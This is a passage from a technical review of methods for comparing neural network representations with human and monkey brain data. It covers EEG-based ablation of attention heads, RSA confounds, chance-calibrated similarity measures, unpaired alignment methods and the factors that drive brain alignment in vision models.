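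*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) built encoding models from selective units alone, allowing only positive weights and keeping most of them at zero, and found that these units could account for the responses of the corresponding areas. Dipani and Ratan Murty tried a similar constraint and still found selective units neither necessary nor sufficient. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a small set of units can predict an area's responses well, but less well than the whole layer does.

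## Attention heads that resemble human EEG, and what happens when they are removed

Muzellec and Kar found that the units a vision model shares with monkey cortex better predict how people and monkeys behave, but this doesn't show whether the model depends on those units. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in language models in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*. They ranked each model's attention heads by how closely they resembled human EEG during a task, removed them in that order, and measured how well the model could still do the task.

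### A pattern task for people and language models

The parts they removed were *attention heads*. A transformer has many in every layer, and their job is to move information between tokens. For the token it is processing, a head gives each token so far a weight aⱼ, extracts a list of numbers vⱼ from each, and outputs the weighted sum:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-70B, the model that Pinier and colleagues studied in most detail, has 5,120 heads.

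In the task, eight symbols follow an abstract pattern and the last one is missing. If the first seven are AAABAAA, the answer is B. People saw icons and chose from four options. The models read text, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". There were eight patterns, including ABABCDC (answer D) and ABCDDCB (answer A). Each prompt for a model began with three solved examples of the same pattern. A model's answer counted as correct only if the right word was its most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary, so accuracy could fall below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

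The brain data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 adults and recorded their EEG and eye movements. Each time a person's gaze landed on a position in the sequence, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of signal from 17 electrodes over the front of the head. They averaged these signals into one waveform per pattern and defined the dissimilarity of two patterns as 1 minus the correlation of their waveforms. These dissimilarities form an 8 × 8 table with 28 distinct pairs of patterns.

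### Brain, concept and patching scores

Pinier and colleagues gave every head three scores. For the *brain score*, they applied RSA to each head separately. They built a similar 8 × 8 table from the head's outputs at the last token before the answer, then calculated the rank correlation between its 28 dissimilarities and those from the EEG.

The *concept score* measures whether a head represents the pattern regardless of how the prompt presents it. The researchers used 1,200 prompts made of English words, German words or symbols, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. A head scores high if its outputs are more alike for prompts that share a pattern than for prompts that don't.

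The *patching score* estimates how much a head contributes to the correct answer. The researchers scrambled part of every sequence in a prompt to remove the pattern. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For most models, they used a faster approximation of this procedure.

The concept and patching scores come from earlier work on how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. The summed outputs of the heads with the highest patching scores form a *function vector*, which can make a model perform the task when a researcher inserts it into another prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors with *concept vectors*, which are built from the heads with the highest concept scores. It tested seven relations between words,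 such as opposites, each in three formats. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads by concept score and the top 20 by patching score had none in common. In the other three models, they shared at most four.

The two kinds of vector also had different effects. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites and French translations, and ended with the word "salty". Adding a function vector for opposites taken from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. But a function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model produce an opening bracket, as if it were about to list an option. The concept vector from the same multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. So the heads that most affect the answer are not the ones that represent the relation most abstractly, and a brain score could be related to one property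 without the other.

### Removing heads from 17 models

Pinier and colleagues found almost no relation between brain scores and patching scores. The rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores was higher on average, at 0.10, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every Qwen model that had received further training to follow instructions.

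A correlation across all heads could miss a relation among the few that matter. Opiełka and colleagues found that most heads have a patching score near zero, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. In Llama-3.1-70B, the fast approximation and the full procedure agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but their rankings of all the heads correlated at only 0.60.

The ablation results don't have this problem. Pinier and colleagues gradually set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The last column counts the models in which removing heads in ranked order reduced accuracy more than random removal, averaged over the first 30% of heads.

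| Heads removed in order of | Peak loss beyond random (points) | Heads removed at the peak | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% | 17 of 17 models |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% | 17 of 17 models |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% | 15 of 17 models |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 heads in order of patching score lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%. Removing heads in order of brain score lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones.

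The large effect of removing the function-vector heads is mostly a check on the method, since the patching score selects heads for their effect on the answer. Comparing the brain score with the concept score is fairer, because both select heads by what they represent. The brain score is worse than the concept score at identifying which heads matter, but in most models it is still better than choosing at random.

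### Novelty and repetition heads

Pinier and colleagues examined which symbols the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B attend to. Nine of them, which the researchers call *novelty heads*, attend more to a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven *repetition heads* attend more to repeated symbols, and the other four resemble both groups. The researchers then used each group's average attention as a template to find similar heads in all 17 models.

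On average, novelty heads made up 44.4% of the 20 most brain-like heads in a model and 46.7% of all its heads, so they aren't especially brain-like. Repetition heads were slightly overrepresented, at 22.6% of the top 20 and 17.5% of all heads.

Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more, on average, than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random ones. Llama-3.1-70B still had 63.5% accuracy without the 800 heads most similar to the novelty template, but fell below 50% without 800 random heads. The researchers also found no important role for novelty heads in eight other tests, including recalling facts from a prompt and working out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that novelty heads may be a by-product of the architecture. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when its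 output hardly matters.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix, run only on Llama-3.1-70B, casts doubt on this contrast. The random heads in the main test came from anywhere in the network, so a group could look unimportant because its heads are in less important layers. The researchers therefore compared removing 130 repetition heads with removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15. Removing 25 random heads of neither type, from the same layers as the repetition heads, did about as much harm as removing all 130 repetition heads. Much of the difference in the main test may therefore come from which layers the heads are in, rather than from what they attend to.

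The repetition heads also show that a feature can survive the removal of heads that seem to carry it. Heads that resemble the repetition template tend to have high concept scores, so they might have been building the model's representation of the pattern. But after the researchers removed 130 of them, a classifier could still identify the pattern on every trial from the outputs of later concept heads.

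Novelty heads also attend to the symbols that people look at longest. After the researchers removed general preferences for certain positions, the correlation between novelty heads' attention and human gaze averaged 0.37 and was positive in all 17 models. However, in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the answer. The correlation was 0.47 for those five patterns and 0.12 for the other three, so people and novelty heads may both attend to that symbol because it is the answer, not because it is the odd one out. The function-vector heads, which do affect the model's performance, also attend to that symbol in those five patterns, so where a head attends is not enough to show whether the model depends on it.

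### How much the EEG table can support

A score based on 28 pairs is very noisy. If the pairs were independent, a head unrelated to the brain would typically score about 0.19 above or below zero, and about 20 of 5,120 such heads would score above 0.5 by chance. But each pattern appears in seven pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and chance scores could be even larger. The heads at the top of the brain ranking may therefore include many that don't resemble the brain at all, which would make removing the top heads look less harmful. Testing 17 models doesn't reduce this problem, because they were all compared with the same EEG table.

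The table also averages over people, giving more weight to those with more usable recordings, so one person whose brain responded differently would hardly affect it. It covers only the front of the head, and it reflects how people inspected the icons and how hard they found each pattern, as well as any reasoning. People saw pictures without solved examples, whereas the models read text that included three. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that other electrodes, or fMRI, might pick out different heads.

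Ablation can also underestimate what a head does. Suppose two heads supply the same information, later layers need only one of them, and only one resembles the brain. If heads are removed in order of brain score, the brain-like one goes first, but the other still supplies the information. Removing larger groups reveals the later layers' dependence on that information only once both heads are gone. The results are therefore good evidence that this EEG measure is a poor way to find the most important heads, but much weaker evidence that brain-like heads do nothing.

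### Evidence that brain resemblance and function go together

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, found units that matter to a model and also predict brain activity. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a *localizer*, a short experiment that compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. The team gave a similar test to ten language models, using 240 of each, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences.

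Removing the top 1% of these units stopped the models from producing coherent language. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the removal, one model mostly repeated the word "fool". Removing the same number of random units usually left the sentence intact. Removing even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The selected units also predicted fMRI responses in human language areas better than random units did, especially when the regression used few units.

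The random units weren't matched for activity, so some of the damage may come from removing unusually active units. Delisle and Tan found that a few enormous activations dominate many language models, and removing a unit that carries one could disrupt almost any task. The method also worked less well beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted localizers for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs, but found specialised units for the first in only three models and for the second in only four.

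The localizer comes from neuroscience, but it selects units by what they respond to and uses no brain recordings. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a similar approach to find the units most responsive to 67 English grammatical phenomena, and these units also supported the models' performance. Selecting units by their response to the relevant input can therefore find ones that contribute to performance, whether or not they resemble a brain.

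Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed whole models instead of removing units. They added a linear layer to BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model and trained it to predict fMRI recordings of people reading stories. They updated the rest of each model in the opposite direction, so that its final layer became less useful for this prediction, while also training the model to keep predicting the stories' text. They trained a control model the same way but shuffled the order of the fMRI images, so that there was no real relation between text and brain activity to remove.

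The researchers then compared the models on more than 200 language datasets, counting only statistically significant differences as wins. The control models won more often overall. The results were clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance on one set of recordings, and the results were mixed on the other, where training had removed less of the resemblance to the brain. Models trained to predict brain activity better also beat the control models, but didn't always beat the original models.

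These tests measured how well a new classifier could read linguistic information, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's representations. They don't show whether the model uses that information to produce text. The shuffled control is also less demanding than it seems, because brain recordings reflect the words people read. Training a model to hide information that predicts the recordings will therefore probably remove information about the words. A better control would train the model to hide some other property of the text that is equally easy to predict. If that reduced the classifier's performance as much, the reduction would have little to do with the brain.

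The ablation in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the only one that removes features selected for their match with brain recordings and then tests a model's performance. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on three models that process video, sound and text. For each model, they chose about 100 latents whose activity best followed fMRI responses in people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They removed these latents and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of less brain-like latents with similar activity.

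In Qwen3-Omni, removing the brain-like latents lowered accuracy on OmniBench, a test of questions about images, sound and text, from 61.3% to 51.7%. This loss was 9.1 points larger than the loss from removing the control latents. In the other two models, the difference was close to zero. In Qwen3-Omni, it averaged only 1.7 points across all five benchmarks.

The control latents may also explain some of the OmniBench result. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find well-matched controls for the latents chosen for two of the seven brain networks. They left those two networks out of their main test of brain prediction but included their latents in the accuracy test. At the level of individual tokens, the controls were less active overall than the brain-like latents, so removing them disturbed the model less. The experiment's result is therefore suggestive for one model, but provides little evidence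 that brain-like features matter more in general.

### How these results fit together

A group of important units can resemble the brain more than average even if most brain-like units are unimportant. Suppose a task depends on 100 of a model's 10,000 units, and half of those 100 resemble the brain, compared with 10% of the other 9,900. The important units are five times as likely to resemble the brain, but they make up only 50 of the 1,040 brain-like units. Similarly, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units predict brain activity better than random ones.

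If we instead select units by their resemblance to the brain, we get 1,040 units, of which only 50, or about 5%, matter to the task. Random selection would find 1%, so removing brain-like units does more harm than removing random ones, but much less than removing the 100 important units. The correlation between resemblance and importance is only about 0.13. Pinier and colleagues' ablations show the same pattern, and noise in the EEG table would weaken the correlation further.

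Merlin and Toneva's result is compatible with this because they tried to remove information rather than particular components. If ten heads carry the same information about a sentence, removing the most brain-like one may have no effect. Training the final layer to hide that information affects it regardless of which heads supplied it. A model can therefore rely on information that also predicts brain activity without relying on any one brain-like head.

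To show that a model uses a brain-like feature, researchers must therefore intervene on the feature and compare the effect with that of removing equally active features from the same layers. If the model still performs well, they also need to check whether other parts of the network supply the same information.

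## What the two systems must be shown

Most of the methods described so far depend on pairing two systems' responses to the same item. A unit and a neuron correlate if the pictures that excite one also excite the other. If a researcher shuffled one system's responses, the correlation would average zero, even if the two systems were identical. RSA, CKA, regression and the theorem of Gresele and colleagues also need the pairing. The theorem relies on telling matched pairs from mismatched ones.

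The paired items can differ physically as long as they share the property of interest. Pinier and colleagues paired icons with text that followed the same pattern, and studies of vision and language often pair photographs with captions. But paired items usually share many other properties, and any of these can produce a match.

### Separating animals from curved outlines

Suppose a researcher shows a network and a monkey eight pictures: four animals with curved outlines and four tools with straight edges. One unit in the network outputs 1 for animals and 0 for anything else. One neuron in the monkey responds to the curved outline of any object. The unit and the neuron respond to the same four pictures, so their correlation is 1.

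The match is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 70 ways to pick four pictures out of eight, and only one gives a correlation of 1, so shuffling the pictures would reproduce the match about 1.4% of the time. But the researcher can't conclude from this that the neuron detects animals or that the unit detects curves.

To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs counterexamples, such as a spoon (a curved tool) or a crab (an angular animal). The table shows how the correlation falls as the researcher adds them.

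| Curved animals | Angular animals | Curved tools | Angular tools | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the neuron really responded to animals, the correlation would stay at 1 in every row. A single counterexample would be enough to rule this out if the recordings had no noise, but with real recordings it takes many.

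Animals also tend to share properties other than curvature. They have fur, faces and eyes, and they usually appear outdoors in photographs. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no properties would take 1,024 kinds of picture, some of them impossible to find. So in practice, a match rules out only the alternatives that researchers thought to separate when choosing the pictures.

Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, used visual anagrams, which are images that look like different things when turned, to separate animacy from many other visual properties at once. If the same picture looks like an animal one way up and an object the other way up, its colours, textures and amount of curvature can't explain a difference in response. The study was about how people see animacy, but such images would also suit a comparison between a network and a brain. A unit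 and a neuron that both respond only when the picture looks like an animal would share more than a preference for curves. Turning a picture does change the direction of its edges, so the researcher would need anagrams whose animals appear in various orientations.

### Confounds in the distances between images

RSA can more easily give a misleading result than a correlation between single units, because a high score only requires the same items to be alike in both systems. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, give the example of one system that represents how shiny objects are and another that represents their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. If the systems are shown pictures of these, the distances between pictures are similar in both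 systems and the RSA score is high, although the systems have no feature in common. Dujmović and colleagues call this a *mimic effect*.

They produced the effect in image classifiers by training one network on ordinary photographs from ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The second group learned to rely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories close together in the first network also had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the network trained this way and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories in the first network.

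The same trick worked with recordings from macaque IT cortex. A network that relied entirely on the position of a small patch matched the monkeys' distances as well as a network trained on ImageNet and on the unaltered pictures. The monkeys' recordings came from the original pictures, which had no patches. When the researchers removed the patches from the network's images, its score dropped.

In these experiments, Dujmović and colleagues deliberately copied one system's distances into the positions of the pixels or patches, so the results show that a high score can mislead but not how often it does. They argue that ordinary photographs contain the same kind of confound because categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so systems that each use a different one of these features will tend to produce similar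 distances. Their example is a popular set of images of human and animal faces and bodies and inanimate things. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* estimates that more than 35 publications are based on the images and brain recordings from an influential comparison of human and monkey cortex. Studies that share a set of images also share its confounds, so they can't count as independent replications.

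One remedy is statistical. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, calculate how similar the inputs themselves are and remove that component from both networks' similarity tables before comparing them. Suppose the distances in two networks correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.6 with the distances between the raw images. The correlation that remains after this correction is

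(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.22

so more than half of the apparent agreement came from the images. This kind of correction may also help with untrained networks, which Mahner and colleagues found to share dimensions with one another. But it only removes similarities that the researcher has measured. Distances between pixels say little about whether two outlines are curved, and Dujmović and colleagues warn that regressing out confounds may not be enough. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a shorter version of their argument, calls for experiments that manipulate the images instead.

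### Texture instead of objects

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) points out that making networks more accurate at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting neural responses. Researchers have often taken a network's success at predicting visual cortex as a sign that both recognise objects in the same way, and this finding is a problem for that reading. The paper attributes the agreement between network and cortex to texture.

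*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test this with EEG. Fifty-seven people viewed 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object cut out from its background, and an image that kept the textures but contained no recognisable object. Each version appeared 20 times. The researchers compared dissimilarities in the EEG with those in five kinds of network, fitted the relation on some people and images, and tested it on 15 other people and 100 other images.

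When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to those photographs predicted the EEG only marginally better than their responses to the textures did. A network therefore doesn't need an image of the object to predict most of what it normally predicts about a person looking at it. The predictions were best when both the people and the networks received textures.

Part of this result may come from how Loke and colleagues made the textures, using a pretrained VGG-19 to extract and reproduce the patterns in each photograph. An image made to preserve what one network computes will probably activate related networks in much the same way as the original, so its features will predict the EEG about as well as the original's, whatever the EEG reflects. The images also appeared for only a tenth of a second each in a rapid stream, which may have favoured fast responses to texture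 over slower recognition. Textures made without a network and shown for longer would be a better test.

Another EEG study, *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment*, instead attributes the match to *scene segmentation*, the separation of objects from their surroundings. It trained networks on about a million images from 292 categories, in versions that included objects without backgrounds, backgrounds alone, and backgrounds with the object's silhouette. The EEG recordings came from ten people over 82,160 trials. The two explanations conflict, but under either one, a match over natural photographs is poor evidence for a feature such as "dog". Olah and colleagues' warning about fur and dog detectors also applies here.

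### Sentence length, position and neighbouring sentences

In language studies, the confounds include properties of the experiment as well as of the text. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three datasets from an influential comparison of language models with the brain. In the one it studies most closely, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. Earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set.

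fMRI signals drift slowly, so the readings for neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Suppose a voxel contains only drift, and the correlation between readings is 0.8 for adjacent sentences and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further sentence. If both neighbours of a test sentence are in the training set, the average of their readings correlates with the test reading at 0.88, but if the nearest training sentence is 20 sentences away, the correlation is only 0.01. A regression can use the drift to predict test readings without any information about how the brain processes language, provided the model's activity is similar for sentences from the same passage.

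Feghhi and colleagues found that, with shuffled splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than language models did and accounted for most of the variance that the models explained. They therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring sentences. With these splits, untrained language models explained nothing in the passage dataset beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. For trained models, length, position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, and word order and context added little.

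In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), Hadidi and colleagues extended this work to a wider range of models and recordings and added *word rate*, the number of words a person hears or reads in a given time. They report that position and word rate compete with trained language models at predicting brain responses and fully account for the predictions of untrained ones. The two start-of-text latents in the study by Lepori and colleagues illustrate how easily position can predict brain responses.

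These findings don't show that the whole match is an artefact. Sentence length and word rate are nuisances, but a model and a brain can also share the meaning of a word. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested listeners in Mandarin, English and French, and language models predicted their brain activity in all three. The languages differ in grammar and word order, so a peculiarity of English text is unlikely to explain the match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match depends on whether a model has learned a human language, which shouldn't be the case if it came only from timing or length.

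The cross-lingual study also tested whether surprisal or the number of dimensions each layer uses could explain why some layers predicted brain activity better than others. Neither reproduced the pattern across layers. The study concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought but less informative about shared computation. This limit matters less for identifying features than for explaining how the brain works. If a model and a brain both represent what individual words mean, the match can still help to identify features for word meaning. It gives much less support to features that depend on grammar or context.

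### What counts as chance agreement

Even without a confound, researchers need to know what score two unrelated systems would get. This question is central to a dispute over the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They also cite evidence that networks resemble brains, and suggest that the two face similar tasks and data. If they are right about convergence, more features should recur as networks improve.

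To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers show photographs to the first and their captions to the second. Two measures of similarity are *mutual nearest neighbours* and centred kernel alignment (CKA). For mutual nearest neighbours, researchers list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that appear on both lists.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that chance affects these measures very differently. With n items, two unrelated models share k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours on average, however many units they have. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, that is about 1%. The average CKA of two models after shuffling is instead

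√(ED₁ × ED₂) / (n − 1)

where ED is effective dimensionality, the measure that Kostousov and colleagues used, calculated here for each model on the n items. Wider models usually spread their activity over more dimensions, so their chance score is higher. For pure Gaussian noise with d units in each model, it is roughly d/(n + d).

| Units in each model | CKA by chance, 1,024 items | Shared neighbours by chance |
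|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activity is less evenly spread than noise, so its chance scores are lower, but a raw CKA of 0.5 is still hard to interpret without the chance baseline.

Depth is a second problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best pair. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than the best of a few. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, they can appear to converge even if they don't.

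Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by permutation, using the kind of calibration that Mahner and colleagues applied to their universality scores. They keep one model's rows in place, shuffle the other's 200 times, and calculate a score each time. They sort these 200 scores and the real one from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the threshold. They then rescale the real score so that anything below the threshold counts as zero and a perfect score remains 1. Unrelated models therefore score above zero at most 5% of the time. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers and find the best pair again, because correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best would leave some of the inflation in place.

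They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. The table gives the correlation between a pair's score and the capability of its language model. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after one is rotated to best match the other, and CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
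|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar result, but only for the larger video models.

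"Largely disappears" describes the result for CKA better than "disappears", because a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. The two hypotheses are also closer than their names suggest. Gröger and colleagues point out that convergence on distances would imply convergence on neighbours, so their hypothesis is a weaker version of the original. Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026).

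Calibration doesn't remove confounds. In the example of the animals and curves, shuffling the pictures breaks the link between curves and animals along with everything else. The real correlation is still 1, so the calibrated score is 1 too. Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. When they come in groups, as the sentences of a passage do, a researcher has to account for the groups when shuffling. Otherwise drift or a shared topic can look like agreement above chance.

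### Shared neighbours and sparse features

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They assume that every item has a short list of attributes, which is the same for all models, and that each model gives the attributes its own strengths and directions and adds noise. Two items are then similar in a model mainly because of the attributes they share.

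Suppose a dog and a cat share the attributes "animal" and "pet", while a dog and a wolf share only "animal". In a model that gives both attributes strength 1, with perpendicular directions, the similarity is 2 for dog and cat and 1 for dog and wolf. In a second model that differs only in giving "pet" strength 3, the similarities are 10 and 1. The cat is the dog's nearest neighbour in both models, but the gap between the similarities is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The order of similarities is reliably preserved only if no attribute is too strong and there is little noise or interference between directions.

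If this account is right, models should agree more once a sparse autoencoder has recovered the attributes. Bangachev and colleagues trained autoencoders on a range of models and found that sparse features often matched across vision and language better than the original activity did. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that superposition lowers similarity scores even when two networks have the same features.

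They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement fell roughly with the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would. A word 100 times as common would then have about a tenth of the disagreement. The choice of stimuli can therefore hide a shared feature as well as create a false one. Two networks compared on rare items may not match because neither has learned the items well.

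But these comparisons use the similarities between items, so a high score doesn't show which latent in one model corresponds to which latent in another. Shared neighbours don't show this either, because rotating a representation changes neither its neighbours nor its RSA scores.

### Matching without paired inputs

Some methods can align two systems without information about which items correspond. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) mentions a demonstration that aligned text and vision models without paired examples, and relates it to the idea that only one geometry fits a sufficiently dense sample of reality.

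*Gromov-Wasserstein alignment* does this with the distances inside each system. It looks for the assignment P that minimises

cost = Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Bₖₗ)² Pᵢₖ Pⱼₗ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first system, Bₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second, and Pᵢₖ is the share of weight that links i to k. The sum runs over all four indices. Suppose each system has three items whose pairwise distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the items in the second system are unlabelled. Only one assignment makes all the distances agree, so the method recovers the pairing.

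The method fails when the arrangement is symmetrical. The four images of dogs and cars, indoors and outdoors, form a square in both rotated systems. A square looks the same after eight rotations and reflections, so eight assignments fit perfectly and only one is right. The method could match "dog indoors" with "car outdoors" without any sign of a mistake. Larger collections of natural items are usually less regular, so the method can work on them.

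*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applied the method to networks and human judgements of how similar objects are. CLIP models matched people well, down to individual objects. Networks trained on images without labels or captions matched much less well, though they still grouped objects into broad human-like categories. Both sides of the comparison still covered the same objects, although the method didn't use the labels linking each object across the two sides.

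*Vec2vec*, a method that Jha and colleagues published in 2025, works even when the two models are shown different texts. It translates between their text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models produce for whole passages. Training has three goals: translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the target model's genuine ones, translating an embedding there and back should return the original, and the similarities between passages should be preserved. For the best pairs of models, translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones.

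The texts still have to come from similar distributions. Suppose 70% of one model's passages are about sport and 30% about medicine, and the other model's shares are reversed. A translator that only made the two collections look alike could map sport to medicine, because the proportions would then match. Preserving similarities between embeddings would prevent this only if the two topics had clearly different internal structures. If one model received no medical texts, the other model's medical embeddings would have no counterpart. The usual form of Gromov-Wasserstein alignment has a similar weakness, because it has to assign all the weight on one side to something on the other.

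Neither method identifies single features. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment uses only distances, so it can't distinguish axes any better than RSA can. Vec2vec learns a translation between whole spaces. Like a regression, this translation can mix any number of features without revealing which directions either model uses. A researcher could use the recovered pairs or translations as common inputs and match latents one by one, but alignment errors would lower the correlations.

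Unpaired matching also leaves the confounds in place. If every animal in both collections has a curved outline, the two systems can have the same geometry whether they represent animals or curves. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher would still have to add curved objects that aren't animals, such as spoons, and animals without curved outlines, such as crabs, to both collections.

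## What the two systems must be doing, and how freely one may be fitted to the other

A network and a brain can do very different things with the same picture. An image classifier names the main object, while a person in a scanner may only be judging whether the photograph has appeared before. How well the two match can depend on these tasks as well as on the pictures. It also depends on how freely the researcher can fit one system to the other.

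### How much the training task matters

Networks trained on very different tasks often predict the visual brain about equally well. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, had the highest scores overall, but CLIP and a network trained to infer the three-dimensional layout of scenes were also among the best. In most brain areas, several models scored within the margin of error of the leader. Höfling and colleagues cite Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), who found that vastly different architectures can match the brain about equally well. In that study, the variety of images a network had learned from had the most consistent influence on how well it matched the brain.

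Category labels seem to matter less than the choice of test images. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* compared networks trained with and without labels. In the highest-level visual area it examined, networks trained without labels accounted for 94% of the explainable variance for one set of object pictures but 32% for another. Networks trained with labels accounted for similar shares, 87% and 28%.

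The task can still matter in particular brain regions. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared a standard ImageNet classifier with two versions given further training, one biased towards animals and the other towards objects. In the front part of the ventral visual cortex, the animal-biased version correlated with the brain at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the object-biased version and 0.08 for the standard one. The researchers found no such advantage further back. In the comparison by Mahner and colleagues, task also clearly affected how much networks resemble one another.

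### Size, training and images in DINOv3

Most of these studies use ready-made models, which differ in several ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) instead trained versions of one vision transformer, separately varying its size, amount of training and training images. All the versions learned without labels by the same method, so the study can't show what a different training task would do. The researchers used regression to predict fMRI recordings from eight people, and averaged the correlation between predicted and actual responses over voxels.

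Training had a much larger effect than size. In the largest model, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. In a separate comparison of fully trained models, increasing the parameters from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised it only from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly through better predictions of higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex. These averages are low partly because they cover so much of the brain; the best voxel reached 0.45. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, a study of over 600 models by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, also reports that the benefit of more pretraining eventually levels off.

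The match with early visual areas appeared first during training. Across brain regions, the amount of training needed to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with the region's distance from V1. A network that fails to match the prefrontal cortex may therefore just need more training.

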